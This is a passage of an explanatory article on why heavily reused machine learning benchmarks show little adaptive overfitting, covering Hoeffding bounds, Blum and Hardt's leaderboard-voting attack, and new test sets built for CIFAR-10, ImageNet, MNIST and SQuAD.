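# Why Reused Machine Learning Benchmarks Show So Little Overfitting, and What This Says About Goodhart's Law

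## What is adaptive overfitting, and why was so much of it expected?

In machine learning, a computer fits a general formula, the model, to a large number of examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. To build a model that tells cats from dogs, researchers start with thousands of photographs that people have labelled. They normally split such a collection in two, fitting the model to one part, the training data, and keeping back the other, the test set or holdout, to score the result. The score is usually accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. A test set becomes a benchmark when many research groups score their models on it and compare the results.

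Researchers split the data because they want to know how accurate a model is on photographs in general, and its accuracy on the training data is a poor guide. A large model can memorize its training examples, including the wrong labels, and still fail on new photographs. Statisticians assume that each test example is drawn independently at random from one distribution, and they define a model's population accuracy as its accuracy over that whole distribution. Nobody can observe population accuracy directly, but a test set of 10,000 examples can be used to estimate it, much as a poll of 10,000 voters is used to estimate an election result.

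A test score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the goal it stands for. Test accuracy stands in for population accuracy, which in turn stands in for how well the model does its intended job, on data that may look rather different. The blog post *train test split* (2025) treats the first step as a matter of internal validity and the second as a matter of external validity. Its author is surprised at how strong internal validity has turned out to be, but regards external validity as critically important.

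Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a stronger version, optimizing a proxy hard enough worsens results on the actual goal. Benchmark scores have become targets in machine learning. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls this convention the "iron rule" of the field.

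Adaptive overfitting is the most direct form of the danger for benchmarks. It occurs when scores on a test set rise above population accuracy because researchers used earlier scores on that test set to choose their models. The adaptivity gap is the size of this effect, measured as test set accuracy minus population accuracy. If a model gets 94% of the test set right but would get 91% of the population right, and tuning against the test set produced the difference, the adaptivity gap is three percentage points.

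Researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, and the resulting scores still seem meaningful, although the theory set out below implies they could by now be close to meaningless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This raises two questions: why is there so little overfitting, and is that evidence against Goodhart's law or only a case where the law has little effect?

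### How far off a score can be by luck

Any test score differs somewhat from population accuracy by the luck of the draw, so the first job is to work out how much luck to allow for. Suppose a researcher settles on one model before anyone draws the test set. On each test example the model is right with a probability equal to its population accuracy, and its score behaves like the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray:

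$$\Pr\big(|\text{test accuracy} - \text{population accuracy}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Now let there be $k$ models, all settled in advance. The chance that at least one of several bad things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this inequality as their starting point. Write $\delta$ for the risk of failure one is willing to run, set it equal to that expression, and solve for the error:

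$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The usual test set of MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, has $n = 10{,}000$ examples. With $k = 1{,}000$ models and a 5% risk of failure ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin of error is $\sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2n)} = \sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000} \approx 0.023$. So with 95% probability, all 1,000 scores lie within 2.3 percentage points of the population accuracies they estimate.

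The number of models has little effect here. The allowance is 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 for a million, and it would take about $10^{85}$ models for the formula to permit an error of ten points. This is because the chance of a large error for any one model shrinks exponentially with the size of the test set, so it stays small even when multiplied by a very large number of models.

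Models count as chosen "in advance" if nobody used information from the test set to design them, however they depend on the training data. The bound covers all $k$ scores at once, so it also covers the highest. If a researcher trains a thousand variants from a list drawn up beforehand, scores them all and publishes only the best, its score is still within 2.3 points of its true accuracy. Picking the best of many models is therefore fairly harmless on a test set of this size. The bound no longer applies when researchers use the scores to decide which models to build next.

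### What changes when scores feed back into design

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the model is fixed and the test examples are random. A model is not fixed in this sense if a researcher built it after seeing an earlier score on the same test set. A different draw of test examples would have changed that score, and the researcher might then have built a different model. The model therefore depends on the test set, and the inequality no longer applies to it. In the extreme case, a program that contains a list of the test labels scores 100%, whatever its population accuracy.

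The dependence can arise without cheating. Hardt's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how this happens in a competition. A team keeps refining its current approach if its score improves and tries something different if it gets worse. Either way, the next model incorporates feedback from the holdout, so the assumption behind the classic method no longer holds. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists other ways the dependence can arise, including tuning a model's settings, choosing which variables to include and deciding when to stop training.

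Statisticians had long known a version of this problem. In a simulation known as Freedman's paradox, an analyst fits an equation to data in which the outcome is unrelated to all of the explanatory variables, drops the variables that look unimportant, and refits the equation with the rest. The second fit shows statistically significant relationships because the standard significance test doesn't account for the analyst having used the same data to choose the variables.

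One can try to keep using the bound by counting every model the researcher might have tested. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, do this with a tree. The researcher's first model sits at the root. On a test set of $n$ examples it can receive $n+1$ different scores, from none right to all right, and each score may lead to a different second model. Each of those can again receive $n+1$ scores, so after $k$ scores there are at most $(n+1)^k$ models the researcher could have reached. Because the tree includes the researcher's response to every possible score, one could write it down before drawing the test set, so the bound for fixed models applies to every model in it.

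The earlier formula contained the logarithm of the number of models. With $(n+1)^k$ possible models, that logarithm is $k\ln(n+1)$, so the error may now grow with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k}$. With 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk of failure, the allowance for a model built after seeing ten scores is 6.9 points. After a hundred scores it is 22 points, and after a thousand it is 68, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

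Counting possibilities like this may be far too pessimistic, since most branches of the tree might lead to ordinary models. To find out whether the large errors can occur, we need a strategy that produces them.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Suppose an organizer hides a test set's labels, each either 0 or 1, and returns only a score for each submission. An obvious but slow way to cheat is to submit any list of labels, then change one entry at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. In a test set of 10,000, this reveals every label after about 10,000 submissions. After 1,000 submissions, the cheater knows 1,000 labels and gets half of the other 9,000 right by guessing, for a total of 5,500, or 55%.

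Blum and Hardt describe a strategy that does better with a thousand submissions and is harder to block. The version with the simplest arithmetic works as follows.

1. Submit $k$ lists of labels, each filled in by coin tosses.
2. Wherever a list scores below one half, flip it, turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. A list that scored 49.3% becomes a list that scores 50.7%.
3. For each test example, take a majority vote among the $k$ lists, and submit the result.

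Let $n$ be 10,000 and $k$ be 1,000. A random list's score has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or half a percentage point. After the flipping, every list scores at least 50%, and its distance from 50% is unchanged. A normally distributed quantity is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. So a typical list now scores about 50.4%, and on any given test example each list is right with probability 0.504.

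That edge makes little difference in one list, but the vote combines a thousand of them. For a given example, the expected number of correct votes is $1{,}000 \times 0.504$, or about 504, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000}/2$, or about 15.8. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are correct. That threshold is 4 votes, or about 0.25 standard deviations, below the expected number. A normal variable stays above that point with probability 0.60, so the vote gets about 60% of the test set right.

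Its population accuracy is 50%. For examples outside the test set, the lists contain coin tosses that did not affect any score, so their majority vote is also a coin toss. The adaptivity gap is ten percentage points, more than four times the 2.3 points that luck could plausibly produce among a thousand models fixed in advance.

In general, the expected vote is $\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$ standard deviations on the correct side of a tie, which gives a gap of roughly $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$ when $k$ is well below $n$. This matches the ceiling from the tree argument except for a logarithmic factor, so the worst-case gap for an ordinary holdout does grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Once $k$ approaches $n$, the test set provides no guarantee. Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below one half, rather than flipping them as above. This halves the number of voters and lowers the score in the example to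 about 57%, but the order of growth stays the same.

| Scores seen ($k$) | Error by luck, $k$ models fixed in advance | Gap from the majority vote | Ceiling for any adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points | 68 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points | none |

*Calculated for a test set of 10,000 examples. The error by luck and the ceiling hold with 95% probability.*

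Almost all of the overfitting comes from the last step, combining the lists according to their scores. The thousand random lists do not depend on one another or on any score, so the bound for fixed models applies to them, and the best single list, after flipping, reaches only about 51.7%. Combining the lists produces the ten-point gain with a single round of adaptivity.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example without labels. An analyst has $n$ records with $d$ attributes, all noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then adds the attributes together, flipping the sign of those with negative averages. The true average of this combination is zero, but its sample average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{d/n}$, which for 1,000 attributes and 10,000 records is the same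 0.25 as in the vote. Analysts commonly do something like this when they screen a long list of variables and combine the promising ones.

Blum and Hardt also ran their attack. They created 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for a public leaderboard that worked like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The final vote's public score improved steadily as submissions increased, but its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

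Kaggle limits how often a team may submit and rounds its scores, to five decimal places at the time. Rounding can stop the slow cheat, who has to notice a change of $1/n$. It does little against the voting attack, which still works when the reported scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one percentage point in the example. Blum and Hardt calculate that the attack works despite rounding to five decimals on any test set of up to ten billion examples. Limiting submissions does help, because it keeps $k$ small.

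### The Heritage Health Prize

Hardt also estimated what the attack might have done in a real contest, the $3 million Heritage Health Prize, which Kaggle hosted from April 2011 to April 2013. Entrants predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, and Kaggle computed the public leaderboard from 30% of the 70,943 test cases. Hardt's version of the attack starts from two reasonably good submissions instead of coin tosses, because the predictions are numbers and the leading entries were much better than guesses. It mixes the two at random, patient by patient, and keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two originals. A vote among these mixtures then decides which of the two predictions to use for each patient.

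Hardt estimated that about 700 submissions would have lifted an entrant from rank 146 to rank 6 on the public leaderboard, with the error falling from 0.462 to 0.452. That is a lot, but one team in the contest made 671. The higher rank would not have helped the entrant win the prize, because Kaggle awarded it based on the hidden part of the test set, where the vote does not lower the error.

The ranks are less reliable than the mechanism. Hardt did not have the true labels, so the notebook *The Leaderboard Problem* simulates them from two reference scores that Kaggle had published. The two starting submissions are copies of the simulated answers with independent random noise added. Real submissions tend to be wrong about the same patients, so a vote would improve on them less, and Hardt notes that the improvement is small when the two starting points are too similar. The code also mistakenly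 uses the published score for an all-zeros prediction as a mean square, although the contest's formula takes a square root at the end, so the simulated hospital stays vary more than the real ones did. Hardt warned readers not to treat the numbers as definitive.

### Whether a better scoring rule could prevent it

Dwork and colleagues asked how much the organizer could gain by answering submissions with something other than their plain test-set scores. They borrowed from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's record. If no single test example noticeably influences the answers, an analyst who sees only the answers cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of particular examples. In practice, this means adding a little random noise to every score. The noisy scores stay reliable for roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions, whereas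 plain averages stay reliable for a number proportional to $n$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later summarized the best known guarantee of this general kind as an error of about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ for $k$ up to $n$, compared with $k^{1/2}/\sqrt{n}$ in the plain holdout's worst case.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate on slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$, which matches the number that the method of Dwork and colleagues can answer. Both proofs assume that certain standard cryptographic tools are secure and that the data have many dimensions. In both, the analyst uses codes invented to trace pirated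 films and software to ask questions whose answers gradually reveal which examples are in the sample. An analyst who knows the sample can easily ask a question on which it misrepresents the population.

For a test set of 10,000 examples, $n^2$ is a hundred million. Hardly any benchmark gets close to that many queries, so the impossibility results give little reason to worry about benchmarks. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard rule that reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far, avoids them by answering fewer queries. Popular benchmarks are a concern because they have no such protection. Their owners publish the test sets online, labels included, so anyone can compute an exact score as often as they like. The relevant rate is then the plain $\sqrt{k/n}$, and someone who wanted to cheat could use the labels directly, without the vote.

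### What people expected, and on what grounds

Textbooks had warned about this for decades. Hardt and Recht quote Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who in 1973 described refining a classifier over and over based on its results on the same data. Duda and Hart called this "training on the testing data" and said it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, in a widely used statistics textbook, advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of an analysis.

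In practice, researchers reused test sets heavily. Hardt and Recht estimate that a popular test set has been evaluated tens of thousands of times. Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* mentions more than 15,000 published papers with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and each paper may have involved many unpublished trials. Its test set has 10,000 images, so $k$ is larger than $n$ even if we count only papers, and the worst-case bound guarantees nothing. Hardt writes that benchmarks in general shouldn't have worked, yet did.

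There also seemed to be direct evidence that reusing test sets did harm. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that comparing scores on the reused and fresh test sets in Kaggle competitions frequently reveals significant overfitting, and Hardt wrote the following year that unreliable leaderboards had been widely observed. But Dwork and colleagues cited only two blog posts about particular competitions, Kaggle's own blog and its user forums. People who drop a hundred places in the final ranking have more reason to post about it than people whose two scores agree. Some of those drops may have had nothing to do with reuse, because when many competitors have similar scores, chance differences between the test sets can change many ranks. Nobody had yet compared the two sets of scores across a large number of competitions.

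The mathematics could not fill that gap. The ceiling of order $\sqrt{k\ln(n)/n}$ holds for every possible strategy, including ones no one would adopt, and the majority vote shows that one strategy gets close to it. Neither result depends on what researchers do when they see a score. The vote ignores the content of the test examples and uses the scores only as information about the labels. Someone who trains an image classifier and keeps a change because it gained half a point also uses that information, but only to choose between models that training has already shaped. The ceiling is the same in both cases because it depends only on $k$ and $n$.

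Blum and Hardt's paper on their attack also included one piece of evidence on ordinary behaviour. Kaggle gave them the submission files from a contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and a public leaderboard based on 3,600 test examples. The leading entries' public and private scores differed by about as much as random splits of the data would produce, and the public scores were, if anything, slightly worse. One contest is too little evidence about benchmarks that thousands of people have used for a decade or more. Checking those would require new test samples, which is what Duda and Hart had in mind.

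## What happened when researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks?

Researchers from Berkeley and MIT collected new test images for two of the most heavily used benchmarks in image recognition. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) covered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. If years of tuning had fitted models to the peculiarities of the old test images, the models should do worse on new images of the same kind. They did much worse, but most of the evidence suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the cause. The drop is hard to interpret mainly because new images of the same kind are very hard to collect.

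### Repeating the original recipes

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, contains 60,000 images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images filed under about 75,000 nouns. Paid students picked out clear examples of ten classes, and plenty of usable images remained under the same nouns. To build a new test set, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and drew new images from the 25 most common nouns in each class, in the original proportions. The proportions matter because the most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.

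One author acted as the student labellers and selected about 9,000 candidate images. A second author acted as the supervising researcher and discarded the unclear ones. They removed near-duplicates of the old images and ran no models on the new ones until they had finished the set. The finished set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

ImageNet's organizers never released the labels of its official test set, so researchers tuned their models and reported results on a public "validation set" of 50,000 images. This set served as the test set in practice, and it is the one Recht and colleagues replicated. They downloaded 208,145 candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a named object. An image's selection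 frequency is the share of workers who tick it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object.

The grids also contained some of the old ImageNet pictures, so the same workers judged both. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new pictures per class to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. They checked every picture by hand and replaced the bad ones. The finished set of 10,000 pictures is called ImageNetV2.

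The first paper tested 30 models on CIFAR-10. The second tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. The models covered about a decade of research, from methods that predate deep neural networks to the best networks of 2018.

Every model scored lower on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the neural networks lost about 11 to 14 points, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the top-5 score, which allows a model five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues equate that loss with about five years of progress.

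The rankings, however, barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the four best models kept their places, and no model moved by more than four places. On ImageNet, none of the 67 models moved by more than five places, and those that changed places usually had nearly equal original scores.

### Three parts of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be a model's accuracy on the two test sets, and let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be its population accuracy on the two distributions behind them. Then

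$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

The distribution gap is the change in accuracy caused by a systematic difference between the old and new data, such as new photographs that are blurrier or more ambiguous.

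Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. Nobody had used the new images to design a model, so the ordinary bounds for fixed models apply. With 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images, and about one and a half points for 2,000 images if the model has typical CIFAR-10 accuracy.

The other two parts cannot be separated for a single model, because both contain $P_{\text{old}}$, which nobody can observe. One version of VGG, a widely used network design from 2014, scored 93.0% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new one. The 8.1-point drop could be entirely adaptive overfitting, or the new images could be harder.

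Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. If much of the reported progress were adaptive overfitting, scores on the old test set would keep rising while scores on the new one levelled off, and a graph of many models' new scores against their old scores would flatten.

Recht and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between models' accuracy on the old and new test sets, with slopes greater than one. On CIFAR-10, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.69 points on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76). On ImageNet, the slope was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19).

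For example, a Wide ResNet, a later design than VGG, scored 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 89.7% on the new one. Moving from VGG to Wide ResNet gained 2.9 points on the old images and 4.8 on the new ones. If the 2.9 points had come only from fitting the old test images, the two models would have scored about the same on the new ones. The 4.8-point gain is also too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about two points.

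Some very small gains also carried over. Cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training image, raised the accuracy of one of the best CIFAR-10 networks by only about 0.1 percentage points on the original test set, but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The larger gain is imprecise because it amounts to only about 30 of the 2,000 new images, but there is no sign that the original gain was spurious.

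### How the choice of pictures moved the scores

Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same Flickr candidates. For one, they sampled from pictures that at least 70% of workers had ticked. For the other, they took the ten most frequently ticked pictures in each class.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
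|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Ticked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-ticked pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

*The old ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements.*

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. This is about as large as the differences among all the neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, from 2012, and a few small networks built to match it. Adaptive overfitting cannot explain the variation, because each model has one score on the old test set and therefore the same adaptivity gap whichever new set it is compared with. The 14 points come almost entirely from the choice of pictures.

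This makes a large distribution gap plausible, but it doesn't explain why accuracy still fell by almost 12 points on the matched set. That set was supposed to be no harder than the old one, and its average selection frequency was slightly higher.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in the selection frequencies, because only about ten workers had judged each picture. Unfiltered Flickr pictures are mostly worse than ImageNet's, which had already passed one round of screening. So if eight of ten workers tick a Flickr picture, it is probably somewhat worse than that count suggests and happened to get generous workers. An ImageNet picture with the same count is more likely to be better than its count suggests. Matching the two on their measured frequencies therefore pairs harder new pictures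 with easier old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time. These look identical to the trick coins on the recorded flips, but another ten flips would show the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements, this time from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the first measurement. They attribute the higher overall level to better pay and screening of workers, which should affect both sets alike because the workers could not tell old pictures from new. The votes that Recht and colleagues had collected also suggest that noise in the measurements contributed to the drop in accuracy. When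 Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five votes per picture, which makes the measurements noisier, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated how much accuracy would have dropped if the new pictures had matched the old ones. Reweighting the new pictures by their remeasured frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 votes are still somewhat noisy, and a standard correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6. Their final estimate, from a statistical model of the underlying frequencies, was 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. By that estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from accidentally picking harder pictures.

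The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, another difference between the two sets of pictures, or both, and Engstrom and colleagues note that they cannot separate the two. They also describe other biases, and correcting for these would probably shrink the remainder further. For instance, two generations of workers, with slightly different ideas of what counts as a "throne" or a "nail", had accepted the old pictures, but only one had accepted the new ones.

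The scoring rule may also have contributed to the drop. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) point out that many ImageNet pictures show several objects, while the benchmark accepts only one label. When they allowed each of 315 models as many answers as a picture had valid labels, the gap between the old and new test sets shrank substantially. They cite an estimate that 34.4% of the new pictures have several valid labels, compared with 30.0% of the old ones. If accuracy on each type of picture stayed the same, that difference could lower average accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, which is too little to explain the whole drop. This explanation may overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, if workers tick cluttered pictures less often.

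### What the slopes can show

Much of the slope of 1.69 comes from measuring progress in percentage points, not from later models being even better than their old scores suggest. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and when a test gets harder, a model that scored close to that limit usually loses fewer points than one that scored lower.

Wide ResNet's advantage over VGG grew from 2.9 percentage points on the old test set to 4.8 on the new one, but it shrank as a proportion of VGG's errors. Wide ResNet made 41% fewer errors than VGG on the old test set (4.1% against 7.0%) and 32% fewer on the new one (10.3% against 15.1%), so we can't judge from either measure alone whether the gain held up.

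Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that gives a more natural scale. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

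$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

The probit of a model's accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, increases linearly with the model's skill, so plotting models' probits on one test set against their probits on another gives a straight line. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, the line has a slope of one, and a harder test lowers every model's probit by the same amount.

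We can try this on the CIFAR-10 results. VGG's probit fell by 0.44 between the old and the new test set. In the last column of the table, we apply the same reduction to the other models.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | New score if all images are harder by the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (no deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
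| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% (used to set the shift) |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Best model of 2018 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

*The first two score columns come from the results of Recht and colleagues. The last column is a calculation from them.*

A single increase in difficulty accounts for most of the pattern, including the steep slope of 1.69, so the slope is no reason to think that later models are underrated or overfit less than earlier ones. The best models score at least as high as predicted, which is evidence against growing adaptive overfitting. Suppose tuning had inflated the best model's old score by one point more than VGG's, so that its population accuracy was 97.4% instead of 98.4%. The same calculation would then predict a new score of 93.3%, well below the 95.5% the model achieved and outside the margin of error. This test is quite sensitive, but it assumes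 that the same increase in difficulty applies to all models.

The oldest ImageNet methods also show why slopes in percentage points can mislead. Recht and colleagues included three versions of the Fisher vector, a technique from before deep networks took over. The weakest scored 21.2% on the old images and 15.0% on the new ones, a drop of 6.2 points, compared with 12.5 for AlexNet. From this Fisher vector model to AlexNet, accuracy rose by 35.3 points on the old images and 29.0 on the new ones, a slope of 0.82 that could be mistaken for overfitting. But on the probit scale, one straight line fits all 67 models.

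After the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, the ImageNet slope in percentage points was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. It therefore no longer provides evidence that gains were larger on the new images than on the old ones, but it is still incompatible with large losses. Scores on the old images rose by 26 points between AlexNet and the best network. Even at a slope of 0.92, the low end of the margin, only about two of those points would have failed to carry over.

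### Could every model be overfit by the same amount?

Recht and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap in the argument. If tuning had inflated every model's old score by, say, three percentage points, every model's point on the graph would shift sideways by the same distance, and the slope and rankings would stay the same. This could happen if only the first rounds of tuning on a test set inflated scores.

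One of their side experiments, run for a different purpose, is relevant here. They retrained three CIFAR-10 models five times each. Each time, they moved the old test images into the training data and held out a fifth of the old training images as a substitute test set. If researchers had fitted the models' designs and settings to the particular images in the old test set, accuracy should have been lower on the substitutes. In this experiment, VGG scored 93.6% on the old test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five substitutes. The other two models did slightly better on every substitute than on the old test set. Accuracy also didn't fall in a similar experiment with one ImageNet network.

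This is good evidence against a shared adaptivity gap of several points on CIFAR-10. It isn't conclusive, because developers had also used the training images when choosing their designs, so the substitutes were not completely fresh.

The CIFAR-10 result has a weakness of its own, since nobody has found out what makes the new images harder. Recht and colleagues tried several explanations:

- Retuning a VGG model's settings raised its score on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
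- About 8% of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, which would explain about 0.6 points of the drop for a typical model.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong, and on average they did no worse on the new ones.
- Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

The last test was weak because it had only 3,200 images to learn from, so it could easily have missed a slightly larger share of difficult images. The distribution gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore still inferred by ruling out other explanations, but on ImageNet there is direct evidence that the new images were harder.

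The two studies rule out the possibility that a decade of rising scores came mainly from fitting the old test images. They also make it unlikely that the adaptivity gap grew by more than a few points as models improved. They cannot rule out a gap of a few points shared by all models on ImageNet, or show which of two models is better when their scores differ by half a point. No one controlled how much each model's developers had used the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated what happens when researchers tune every model in a comparison on the test set.

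### The lost digits of MNIST

A better experiment would use unseen examples from the original collection. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, offered something close to this. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the early 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost digits from the archive of scanned handwriting behind MNIST. The original description of the image processing was incomplete, so they adjusted their version until its output matched the published training digits almost pixel for pixel.

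Error rates on the recovered digits were consistently a little higher:

| Method | Error on the 10,000 published digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 (a 1990s convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 (a 2010s convolutional network) | 0.41% | 0.51% |
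| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

*Results for models that Yadav and Bottou trained on the published MNIST training set.*

The largest increase in error is about 0.4 points, after about 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 digits. Some of that increase may have causes other than reuse. The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit based on the most similar training digits, and its main setting is how many of them to use. That leaves little to tune, yet its error rose by about as much as LeNet-5's. The published digits were also not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000. About half of them came from just 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose handwriting was unusually neat. The published scores also have margins of error of around 0.1 to 0.3 points, so several of the differences could be partly due to chance.

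The order of the models was again almost unchanged. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to researchers comparing models on the same examples. If a test set happens to contain many easy digits, all models benefit, and the difference between two of them depends only on the digits that only one of them gets right. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. Researchers could make about 4,500 such comparisons and still conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to separate the two. This calculation assumes that researchers fix the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover adaptive choices, but it suggests why a heavily reused test set can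 still rank models correctly.

### New questions for SQuAD

The benchmarks so far all consist of images. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for a text benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which dates from 2016. Each question is about a passage from Wikipedia, and a model answers by marking a stretch of that passage. The F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a human answer, from 0 to 100.

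Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, taking versions from around the time SQuAD was released. They hired online workers to write questions under nearly the original instructions, which produced 7,938 new examples. SQuAD's organizers had required entrants to upload their models, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them exactly as submitted.

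Scores differed by only 1.5 points on average between the old and new test sets, and the old scores predicted the new ones almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). But the slope of the fitted line was 0.92. An older model fell from 77.2 to 76.5, while the best one, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern of larger drops for later models, although Miller and colleagues emphasize that the line is straight and does not flatten at the top.

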